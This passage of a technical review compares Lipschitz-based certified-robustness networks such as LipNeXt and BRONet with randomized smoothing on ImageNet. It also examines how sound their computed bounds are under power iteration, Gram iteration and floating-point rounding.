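Hu and colleagues list different figures for two of the older networks. They give LiResNet 51 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 18.8 percent at radius 1, but the original LiResNet paper reports 23.0 percent. They give CHORD LiResNet 83 million parameters, the same as for its CIFAR version, but Lai and colleagues report 98 million for the ImageNet network. The size of the 18-block LiResNet is an estimate from its layers.

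At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated images. Training BRONet with generated images narrows that gap to 0.5 points and puts it 0.4 points ahead of the smaller LipNeXt. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads by 8.2 points, but the only comparison is with the 2023 LiResNet, which predates the orthogonal dense layers and the logit annealing loss.

The larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 7.7 points higher than that of BRONet trained on real images alone, but its certified accuracy is only 3.6 points higher. It certifies 72 percent of its correct predictions, compared with 76 percent for BRONet. This may be partly because LipNeXt was trained with a radius of at most 54/255, while BRONet's was 72/255. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet results at radii of 72/255 or 108/255, so it is unknown whether LipNeXt also leads at those radii.

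### Training speed

Hu and colleagues timed the networks on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest LipNeXt on two such machines and converted its time to one:

| Network | Minutes per epoch on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| LiResNet | 5.3 |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 8.9 |
| BRONet | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 17.8 |

They give no time for CHORD LiResNet. At these speeds, training for 400 epochs, as in LiResNet's 2023 run, would take about two and a half days for the smaller LipNeXt and five days for the larger one.

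The smaller LipNeXt takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch as LiResNet, although it does far more arithmetic. If its feature map also has 16×16 positions, its backbone performs about 275 billion multiplications per image, compared with roughly 10 billion for LiResNet's. Nearly all of LipNeXt's multiplications are in large matrix products, which GPUs compute most efficiently.

LipNeXt also benefits from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that runs much faster on these GPUs, although its rounding errors could undermine the guarantee. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit arithmetic. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which common training software barely supports at low precision. The table therefore compares complete systems, including how well each suits current hardware, and does not isolate the effect of keeping weights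 orthogonal.

Fast training may not require avoiding convolutions. Boissin and colleagues report that orthogonal convolutions from their *Orthogonium* library train only about 10 percent slower than ordinary ones on ImageNet, but nobody has used them in a certified network as large as LipNeXt.

### Width, depth and size

To find out how LipNeXt scales, Hu and colleagues trained it at radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In one series they widened a 32-block network, and in another they deepened a network with 2,048 channels. Each row roughly doubles the parameter count:

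| Parameters (millions) | Channels, at 32 blocks | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Blocks, at 2,048 channels | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 128 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

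Each doubling of model size through added width raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Depth helps as much as width up to 32 blocks and then much less. One reason may be that a feature can move only one position per block, so on a 16×16 map that wraps around, it takes 16 blocks before every position can influence every other. Beyond that depth, extra blocks add processing but don't connect any new positions.

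Two entries look wrong. The 8-block network's clean accuracy of 30.7 percent implies that it certifies 73 percent of its correct predictions, while every other network in the table certifies 56 to 58 percent. Its true clean accuracy is probably near 40 percent. The 128-block network's certified accuracy is listed as 26.8 percent, but it is 28.9 percent in another experiment, where Hu and colleagues compared network shapes at 1 billion parameters. If the higher figure is right, added depth still helped beyond 64 blocks.

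In the fixed-size experiment, certified accuracy was 28.6 percent with 8 blocks, 29.2 with 16, 30.0 with 32 and 29.6 with 64. The 32-block network is the best whichever figure is used for the 64-block one, but the shape matters little, since even the 8-block network, with 8,192 channels, scores only 1.4 points lower.

More parameters did not always help on the small datasets. Widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2 to 73.2 percent but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3. Generated images made further growth useful at 36/255. On CIFAR-100 with these images, growing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at that radius from 51.2 to 55.2 percent. That jump is suspiciously large, since clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points and certified accuracy at 72/255 by only 0.7.

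### How much of the lead comes from size

LipNeXt leads on ImageNet, but it has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. Nobody has trained the two at equal size on the full dataset, so the effect of LipNeXt's design has to be estimated from other comparisons.

On smaller datasets, LipNeXt leads at nearly equal size. These networks all trained on real images only, and certified accuracy is at 36/255:

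| Dataset | BRONet, 68–75 million parameters (%) | LipNeXt, 64 million (%) | LipNeXt, 256 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

At equal size, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Quadrupling its size adds another two to three points. On 400 ImageNet classes, the smallest LipNeXt certified 22.9 percent at radius 1, compared with 20.4 percent for the 2023 LiResNet on its own random choice of 400 classes. That LiResNet was larger, with about 100 million parameters to the LipNeXt's 64 million, but its training recipe was older.

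A rough extrapolation on the full dataset is less favourable to LipNeXt. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 points. The larger network would have to be halved between four and five times to reach BRONet's size. If each halving lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 points, a LipNeXt of that size would reach about 37 percent, slightly less than BRONet's 37.6. This estimate is weak because it rests on one pair of networks, but it suggests that size could account for LipNeXt's entire lead.

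Parameter counts also overstate LipNeXt's flexibility. A d×d orthogonal matrix has only about d²/2 independent values, and some of R's are redundant because rotating channels within a group that moves together changes R but not the result of the shift. If the largest network moves a quarter of its channels, its matrices have roughly 0.8 billion independent values. This narrows the gap between LipNeXt and BRONet, but by an unknown amount, because BRONet's stored weights are partly redundant too.

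Training time is a more useful measure for choosing between the designs. The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 15 percent less time per epoch than BRONet, and its certified accuracy is 2.7 points higher without generated images. LipNeXt's main contribution on ImageNet is therefore making a much larger network practical to train. It is still unclear whether the block is also better at a fixed size.

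### Later results in 2026

LipNeXt still holds the highest deterministic ℓ2 results on ImageNet at both radii. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) listed LipNeXt's two networks at the top of its deterministic results at 36/255. The list omits BRONet, whose 40.7 percent would fall between them.

In May 2026, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues reported 45.7 percent certified accuracy at radius 1 without randomized smoothing, about twice LipNeXt's 22.4 percent, in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They fine-tune a pretrained image encoder so that each class forms an approximately Gaussian cloud of features, and assign a new image to the class whose cloud fits it best. They prove how far a point can move in feature space before its class changes, then divide that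 distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant to get a radius for the image.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate that constant with CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and statistically extrapolates to the steepest one. If the estimate is lower than the true constant, the radius is too large and an adversarial image may lie inside it. The 45.7 percent is therefore an estimate of robustness, not a certified accuracy. The method also takes 2.7 minutes per image, whereas LipNeXt needs a single forward pass.

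## How sound and how tight the computed bounds are

A certificate is sound only if the Lipschitz bound K is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. The norms computed by power iteration can be too low, as can the slopes sampled by CLEVER. A sound bound can still be loose, which leaves some robust images uncertified.

### Errors in power iteration

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small. LiResNet's K is a product of 15 norms, so underestimating each by 0.1 percent makes the radius 1.5 percent too large. Near a radius of 36/255, this error would add less than 0.2 points to certified accuracy, because certified accuracy in the re-run of LiResNet on ImageNet falls by about 0.3 points per 1/255 of radius.

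Larger errors are hard to notice, because the estimate can almost stop changing long before it is accurate. Suppose a layer acts on 150,528 values, with one singular value of 1.01 and the rest equal to 1. In a random starting vector, typically 1/150,528 of the squared length lies in the direction that the layer stretches most. Each round raises that share by about 4 percent, so after 100 rounds it is only 0.04 percent and the estimate is 1.000004. The share reaches one half only after about 300 rounds. A program that stops when the estimate stops changing would return a norm of 1.00. If all 15 layers were like this, the radius would be 16 percent too large, and certified accuracy at 36/255 would be nearly two points too high.

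Errors this large are unlikely if the program reuses the vector it saved for each layer during training, since that vector has been through hundreds of thousands of rounds of power iteration while the weights changed slowly. Leino and colleagues also ran the iteration to convergence before certifying. Hu, Leino and colleagues don't state how many rounds they ran for CHORD LiResNet, so the error in its radii is unknown. BRONet needs power iteration for only seven layers, and LipNeXt needs none.

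### Gram iteration

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It uses two facts: the spectral norm of AᵀA is the square of A's, and a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. The procedure is:

1. Start with A = W.
2. Replace A with AᵀA, and repeat this n times.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result and take its square root n times.

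For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bounds after zero, one and two rounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Each is safe to use because it is above the spectral norm of 2, whereas power iteration's estimates for this matrix stay below 2.

The method converges most slowly for orthogonal matrices, because their singular values are all equal and contribute equally to the Frobenius norm. For an orthogonal matrix with 2,048 rows, the bound is still 0.09 percent too high after 12 rounds. With 15 such layers, the radius would be 1.4 percent too small, which slightly lowers certified accuracy but keeps the guarantee valid.

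Gram iteration is practical for an ImageNet network. A zero-padded 3×3 convolution on a 16×16 map is part of a circular convolution on an 18×18 map, so its norm is at most that of the circular one. The Fourier transform splits the circular convolution into 324 matrices, each 588×588 in LiResNet. Running twelve iterations for each of the 12 blocks takes about as much arithmetic as running the backbone on 4,000 images, and this only has to be done once for a trained network, however many images it certifies.

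### Layers that are only approximately orthogonal

Orthogonal layers need no measurement if the program really produces orthogonal matrices. SOC's matrices are only approximately orthogonal because it cuts off the series for the matrix exponential. Lai and colleagues cite a finding by Béthune and colleagues that SOC layers can exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for this reason. Only errors that lengthen vectors threaten the guarantee, and whether the error lengthens or shortens them depends on where the series stops. For a rotation by 2 radians, stopping after the third power makes vectors 20 percent too long, stopping after the fourth makes them 25 percent too short, and stopping after the sixth makes them 2 percent too long.

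LOT computes an inverse matrix square root with Newton's method. Lai and colleagues initialized its weights with common random values instead of the identity and found that the result was still far from orthogonal after 50 steps, five times the recommended number, even in 64-bit arithmetic. They measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which should be 1. This ratio doesn't show whether the largest singular value exceeds 1. In exact arithmetic that value usually wouldn't, because each Newton step changes a singular value s to ½s(3 − s²), which stays between 0 and 1 if s does. A very small s grows by a factor of only 1.5 per step, so stopping before convergence leaves some singular values too small. This weakens the signal and loosens the bound, but the certificate remains valid unless rounding errors push a singular value above 1.

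BRONet's padding can also loosen the computed bound but not invalidate it. On the smaller datasets, cropping the padded border discards any signal that has spread into it, so the output has a slightly smaller norm than the input. The ImageNet version keeps the border and avoids this loss.

LipNeXt's truncated exponential introduces very small errors, which a singular value decomposition removes at the end of each epoch. LipNeXt's use of bfloat16 is a bigger concern, because the format keeps only eight significant bits and storing a number can change it by up to 0.4 percent. Rounding every entry of a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 typically raises its largest singular value by about 0.2 percent. LipNeXt multiplies by 64 such matrices, so its Lipschitz bound could rise from 1 to about 1.15. Accounting for this increase would lower its certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 by roughly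 two points, more than its half-point lead over BRONet.

Hu and colleagues state that they train LipNeXt in bfloat16 but not in which precision they certify it. Training programs often keep a more precise float32 copy of the weights, and certifying with that copy would largely avoid the problem. A simple check would settle the matter for any stored matrix X, because

‖X‖² ≤ 1 + ‖XᵀX − I‖_F,

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. The check takes one matrix multiplication per matrix. For the largest LipNeXt, that is about as much arithmetic as classifying 23 images. If the weights are orthogonal to float32 accuracy, it proves a total bound within a small fraction of a percent of 1.

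### Rounding in the certifier

Even with perfectly orthogonal layers, a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit this rounding. They began with two-class linear classifiers, where the distance to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, but rounding can make the computed distance slightly larger. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the prediction.

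The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23 percent for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and on up to 15 percent for an MNIST neural network. These rates use the perturbation's length as computed by ordinary software, which may round it down. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to stay within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero. The neural network's certificates came from a verifier that propagates bounds through the layers, not from a Lipschitz constant.

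Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't always work, because the size of the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could still find attacks within some radii after reducing them by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. An ImageNet certifier could use it for the final step with little extra computation, but the logits used in that step would still contain rounding error from the network.

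### Rounding in the network

In 2025, Tobler, Syeda and Murray removed rounding from the certifier by computing norms and margins as exact fractions. A formal proof shows that their program certifies only robust predictions, assuming that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the Lipschitz bound is loose enough that certificates remain valid despite the network's rounding errors.

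The verified program's certificates don't always hold. For networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murray found pairs of inputs that contradicted them, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no contradiction for any certified test image.

Murray then altered the weights as an attacker might. Adding 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer, and subtracting its effect in the output layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In float32, the large numbers cause rounding errors that exceed small margins. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those approved, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204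 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9 percent of the certificates. Anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted source therefore has to account for rounding in the network too.

Murray's solution subtracts two further terms from the margin:

margin − K_ji · ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre bounds how far rounding can move the margin at the image itself, and E_ball does the same for every other point within the radius. The certifier computes both layer by layer from the spectral norms, the length of the image and the precision of the number format. It can tighten them by also running the network in the more precise float64 format. The table gives certified accuracy for networks that run in float32:

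| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding (%) | Worst-case rounding (%) | With float64 measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

These are small networks of fully connected layers and ReLUs, with at most about 4.5 million parameters. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with tens of hours in the earlier program, which used exact fractions. Murray runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven limit on its rounding error. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

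### What an ImageNet model would need

Rounding lowers the CIFAR-10 figure so much because the error bounds grow with the image's ℓ2 norm, while the error a certificate can tolerate depends on the margin. The average CIFAR-10 image has a norm 207 times the radius. For a mid-grey ImageNet image, the norm is about 1,400 times the 36/255 radius, so worst-case bounds in float32 would probably leave few certificates. Float64 rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller, and Murray lost no certificates in that format. Running an ImageNet network in float64 is therefore the most promising route, though the guarantee would hold only if the deployed network also runs in float64.

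Murray's proofs would need extending to cover some of the layers in these networks. Murray expects the existing proofs to work for zero-padded convolutions, given sound bounds on their norms. Ordinary residual connections are expected to need one more error term, which LiResNet could avoid by merging each skip connection into the convolution's kernel before certification. MinMax adds no rounding error because it only compares and reorders numbers, but Murray's theorems don't cover it because they apply only to activations that act on each value separately. BRONet's Fourier transforms and the ℓ2 pooling in BRONet and LipNeXt do add rounding error, so each would need its own error bound.

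This method cannot certify LipNeXt as it runs in bfloat16. Its error bounds become useless once the number of products in a sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, reaches 1. For the largest LipNeXt, this value is 23. GPUs usually add low-precision products in float32, which is more accurate than this calculation assumes, but Murray leaves modelling float32 addition to future work.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

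To see how much robustness a certificate misses, researchers compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. The usual tool is AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that need no tuning. The table compares the two for CHORD LiResNet and for the smaller BRONet:

| Dataset | Radius | CHORD LiResNet, certified (%) | CHORD LiResNet, under AutoAttack (%) | BRONet, certified (%) | BRONet, under AutoAttack (%) |
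|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 40.4 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 40.0 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 29.0 | 42.2 | 19.4 | 35.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 37.0 | 42.9 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255 | 26.8 | 38.1 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
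| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 |

The gap is 4 to 7 points at 36/255 and 13 to 22 points at 108/255. It is smaller for CHORD LiResNet, but that network was also trained on generated images, so the comparison doesn't show that its layers give tighter bounds. Neither network's paper reports AutoAttack results on ImageNet.

The gap consists of robust images that the certificate misses and vulnerable images on which the attack fails. Telling them apart requires a complete verifier, which either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues note, and no complete verifier is practical for networks this large. Loose certificates probably account for most of the gap, because AutoAttack relies heavily on gradients, which near-orthogonal layers keep from fading.

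The gap was larger in Murray's CIFAR-10 network, which uses ReLU and no orthogonal layers. At the same radius of 0.141, 20.5 percent of the test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. That figure includes misclassified images, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

Lai and colleagues also treat AutoAttack as a check on soundness, since a valid certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack. The check is weak, and it would have missed an error in SLL. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public SLL code produced layers that broke their Lipschitz bound. The original certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 65.8, 58.4 and 51.3 percent at the three radii, and later papers list 64.8, 55.7 and 47.1 percent. The original figures were inflated but still below the accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 70.3, 65.4 and 60.2 percent.

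### Why tight certificates need capacity

A certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the steepest rate the Lipschitz bound allows all the way to the boundary. In *Limitations of piecewise linearity for efficient robustness certification* (2023), Leino argues that meeting this condition takes more capacity than representing the boundary. Networks built from linear layers and MinMax, ReLU or β-Abs are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each.

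A corner in the decision boundary shows why a piecewise linear function can certify less than the true distance. Suppose one class occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are negative. From a point (a, b) with both coordinates positive, the nearest point of that class is the corner, at distance √(a² + b²). Points at equal distance from the corner form an arc, which a piecewise linear function can only approximate with straight segments. The function max(a, b) has slope 1 and puts the boundary in exactly the right place, but at (1, 1) it certifies a radius of 1 when the true distance is 1.41.

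Adding a third piece, (a + b)/√2, makes the certificate exact on the diagonal and reduces the worst loss from 29 to 8 percent. Five evenly spaced pieces reduce it to 2 percent. The extra pieces tighten the certificate without moving the boundary. The number of pieces needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hu, Leino and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to enlarge Lipschitz networks. They also cite a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke that robust classification needs extra capacity even without certification.

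The ℓ2 pooling in BRONet's ImageNet version and in LipNeXt computes √(a² + b²) directly, so these networks aren't entirely piecewise linear. In BRONet's ImageNet experiments, pooling helped less at the two larger radii than at 36/255. If it helped by rounding off the corners where linear pieces meet, we would expect the opposite, because loose certificates do the most harm at large radii.

Scaling up LipNeXt supports the argument only weakly. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening the network to sixteen times as many parameters raised the certified share of its correct predictions from 57 to 58 percent. Most of the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly. But the newly correct images may have had small margins, which would hide some tightening of the bounds on the others.

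## Comparison with randomized smoothing at equal radii

Randomized smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4 percent of images, while a smoothing method from 2022 certifies 54.3 percent. However, smoothing needs thousands of forward passes per image, and its certificates have a small chance of being false.

### From votes to a radius

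Smoothing can use any classifier as its base. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and predicts the class that the base classifier would return most often. Lecuyer and colleagues used the idea for the first certified ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work uses. If the base classifier returns the top class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then no perturbation shorter than

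R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction. Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.5.

The proof derives the radius from the worst-case base classifier. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. Among all classifiers that give the top class a share p of the votes at the original image, the one whose share falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share at the perturbed image is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to ½ when ‖δ‖ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since such a classifier could exist, p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

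Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz certification. If p_c(x) is the probability that the base classifier returns class c when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x, the score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore has a useful bound with any architecture, but it can only estimate the scores, because nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large neural network. A Lipschitz network computes its scores directly but needs a special architecture to get such a bound.

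Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The bound is too high at most 0.1 percent of the time.
4. If p is above ½, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

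If the candidate wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, p is about 0.989. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then 0.57.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the probability is 1. A class with probability 0.001^(1/n) would win n votes in a row 0.1 percent of the time, so this is the highest lower bound that n votes can support. For 100,000 votes it is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ:

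| Votes | Highest possible p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,950 | 0.9965 | 2.69σ | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Taking ten times as many votes raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ, so certifying large radii requires more noise. But noise makes images harder to recognize. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67 percent with σ = 0.25 to 57 percent with σ = 0.5 and 44 percent with σ = 1. Papers on smoothing therefore usually report the best accuracy at each radius across several noise levels.

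### Cleaning the image first

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224×224 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about the same as the length of a uniformly mid-grey image. An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on noisy images. It certified 49 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37 percent at radius 1.

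Denoised smoothing (Salman et al., 2020) instead removes the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers and reached 33 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) raised this to 71.1 percent by using a diffusion model as the denoiser, and reached 54.3 percent at radius 1.

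At timestep t, which sets the noise level, a diffusion model expects the mixture √α_t · image + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1. To match a given σ, one picks the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles σ. For example, σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 1, so α_t = ½.

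Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model once and use its estimate of the clean image. Denoising over many steps, as in image generation, adds a little new noise at each step and produces sharper images, but it can introduce details that belong to another class. The single-step estimate is blurrier but mostly faithful to the original.

Training on many noise levels also makes a better denoiser. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly identified 72.3 percent of the images denoised by a standard diffusion model, which trains on many noise levels, compared with 60.1 percent of those denoised by a model trained only at σ = 0.5.

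The denoiser doesn't remove the noise perfectly, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) draw random noise for each training image, adjust it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss, and fine-tune the classifier on the denoised image. They report 74 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 64 percent at radius 1, but they tested only 100 images. Fine-tuning the same classifier with unadjusted noise gave 68 and 59 percent.

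### ImageNet results at equal radii

In the table below, "at least" marks a lower bound on accuracy at radius 36/255, taken from the same system's accuracy at radius 0.5. Where the table lists two clean accuracies together, each comes from the setting used for the radius beside it.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 0.5 (%) | Certified, 1 (%) | Certified, 2 (%) | Certified, 3 (%) |
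|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 (36/255), 41.0 (1) | 41.2 | – | 22.4 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 67 (0.5), 57 (1) | at least 49 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| ResNet-50, Zargarbashi and colleagues | 60.0 | 56.1 | 47.6 | – | – | – |
| Denoised, Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 (0.5), 77.1 (1) | at least 71.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Denoised, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 (0.5 and 1) | at least 74 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

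At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is between 29.9 and 41.6 percentage points lower than that of the 2022 denoised smoothing system. The upper limit comes from the smoothing system's clean accuracy of 82.8 percent, which its certified accuracy can't exceed. At radius 1, LipNeXt trails by 31.9 points.

Zargarbashi and colleagues provide a direct smoothing result at radius 0.14. Their ResNet-50, trained on images with noise of σ = 0.5 and tested with 2,000 noisy copies per image, certified 14.9 percentage points more than LipNeXt. The results for their denoised system are harder to interpret. It certified 51.6 percent at radius 0.5, compared with 67.8 percent for Carlini and colleagues at the same noise level. It gave a stable prediction for 91.8 percent of the images but got only 59.4 percent right, which suggests a problem with the classifier or the image preparation.

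### Differences between the experiments

| System | Noisy copies per image | Test images | Standard error at radius 1 (points) | Training data from outside ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | none | 50,000 | 0.2 | no |
| ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | 500 | 2.2 | no |
| Denoised, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 | yes |
| Denoised, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,100 | 100 | 4.8 | yes |

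Sampling error could change the order of the smoothing methods but could not explain their lead over LipNeXt, since the 31.9-point difference at radius 1 is about 20 standard errors. The small test sets make recent progress in smoothing hard to judge. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), another variant, reports ImageNet results on 250 images, which gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points.

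Choosing the best noise level for each radius matters little. With σ = 0.5 throughout, the denoised system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 67.8 percent at radius 0.5 and 54.3 percent at radius 1. Allowing a second noise level raises only the result at radius 0.5, by 3.3 points. Hu and colleagues even train a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so choosing the noise level by radius doesn't put LipNeXt at a disadvantage.

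Outside data explains part of the gap. BEiT, the classifier in the 2022 system, has 305 million parameters and learned from a larger dataset before training on ImageNet. Without smoothing, it classifies 88.6 percent of clean images correctly. Among the smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues list without outside data, the best certifies 57.0 percent at radius 0.5 and 44.6 percent at radius 1, and the latter is still twice LipNeXt's accuracy. Outside data and better denoising together therefore account for about 10 points of the 31.9-point gap at radius 1, and at least 22 points remain.

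### Where the gap comes from

At radius 1, LipNeXt classifies 41.0 percent of clean images correctly, which is 13.3 points below the certified accuracy of the 2022 smoothing system. Even a verifier that certified every robust prediction couldn't close the gap for this network, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The same is true at radius 36/255, where LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0 percent and smoothing's certified accuracy is at least 71.1 percent.

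Smoothing also certifies a larger share of its correct predictions. At radius 1, the 2022 system certifies 70 percent of them and LipNeXt 55 percent. If LipNeXt kept its clean accuracy but certified 70 percent of its correct predictions, its certified accuracy would rise from 22.4 to 28.9 percent. That would close only about a fifth of the gap, so most of the gap comes from LipNeXt's lower clean accuracy.

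The ResNet-50 at 0.14 has a clean accuracy of 60.0 percent, only 3.0 points higher than LipNeXt's, but it certifies 93 percent of its correct predictions, compared with 72 percent for LipNeXt. Here, most of the gap in certified accuracy comes from the share of correct predictions each system can certify. Wider margins or a tighter bound would therefore help LipNeXt considerably against a smoothed network of similar clean accuracy.

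Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy, so a tighter certification method might let a newly trained network classify more images correctly, even though it couldn't correct the existing network's errors.

The smoothed classifiers also show that a small Lipschitz constant is not itself the obstacle. Multiplying their scores by σ gives functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whose margins certify more than half of the tested ImageNet images at radius 1, with a small chance that some of the certificates are false. But computing these functions requires averaging over a huge number of noisy copies of each image, and nobody has shown that a network of practical size can do the same in one pass. The result supports the view of Hu, Leino and colleagues that no one has shown the gap to be a fundamental limit of deterministic certification.

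Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on large image-text datasets to future work. That experiment would show how much of the benefit that randomized smoothing gets from outside data a Lipschitz network can also get.

### A closer contest on CIFAR-10

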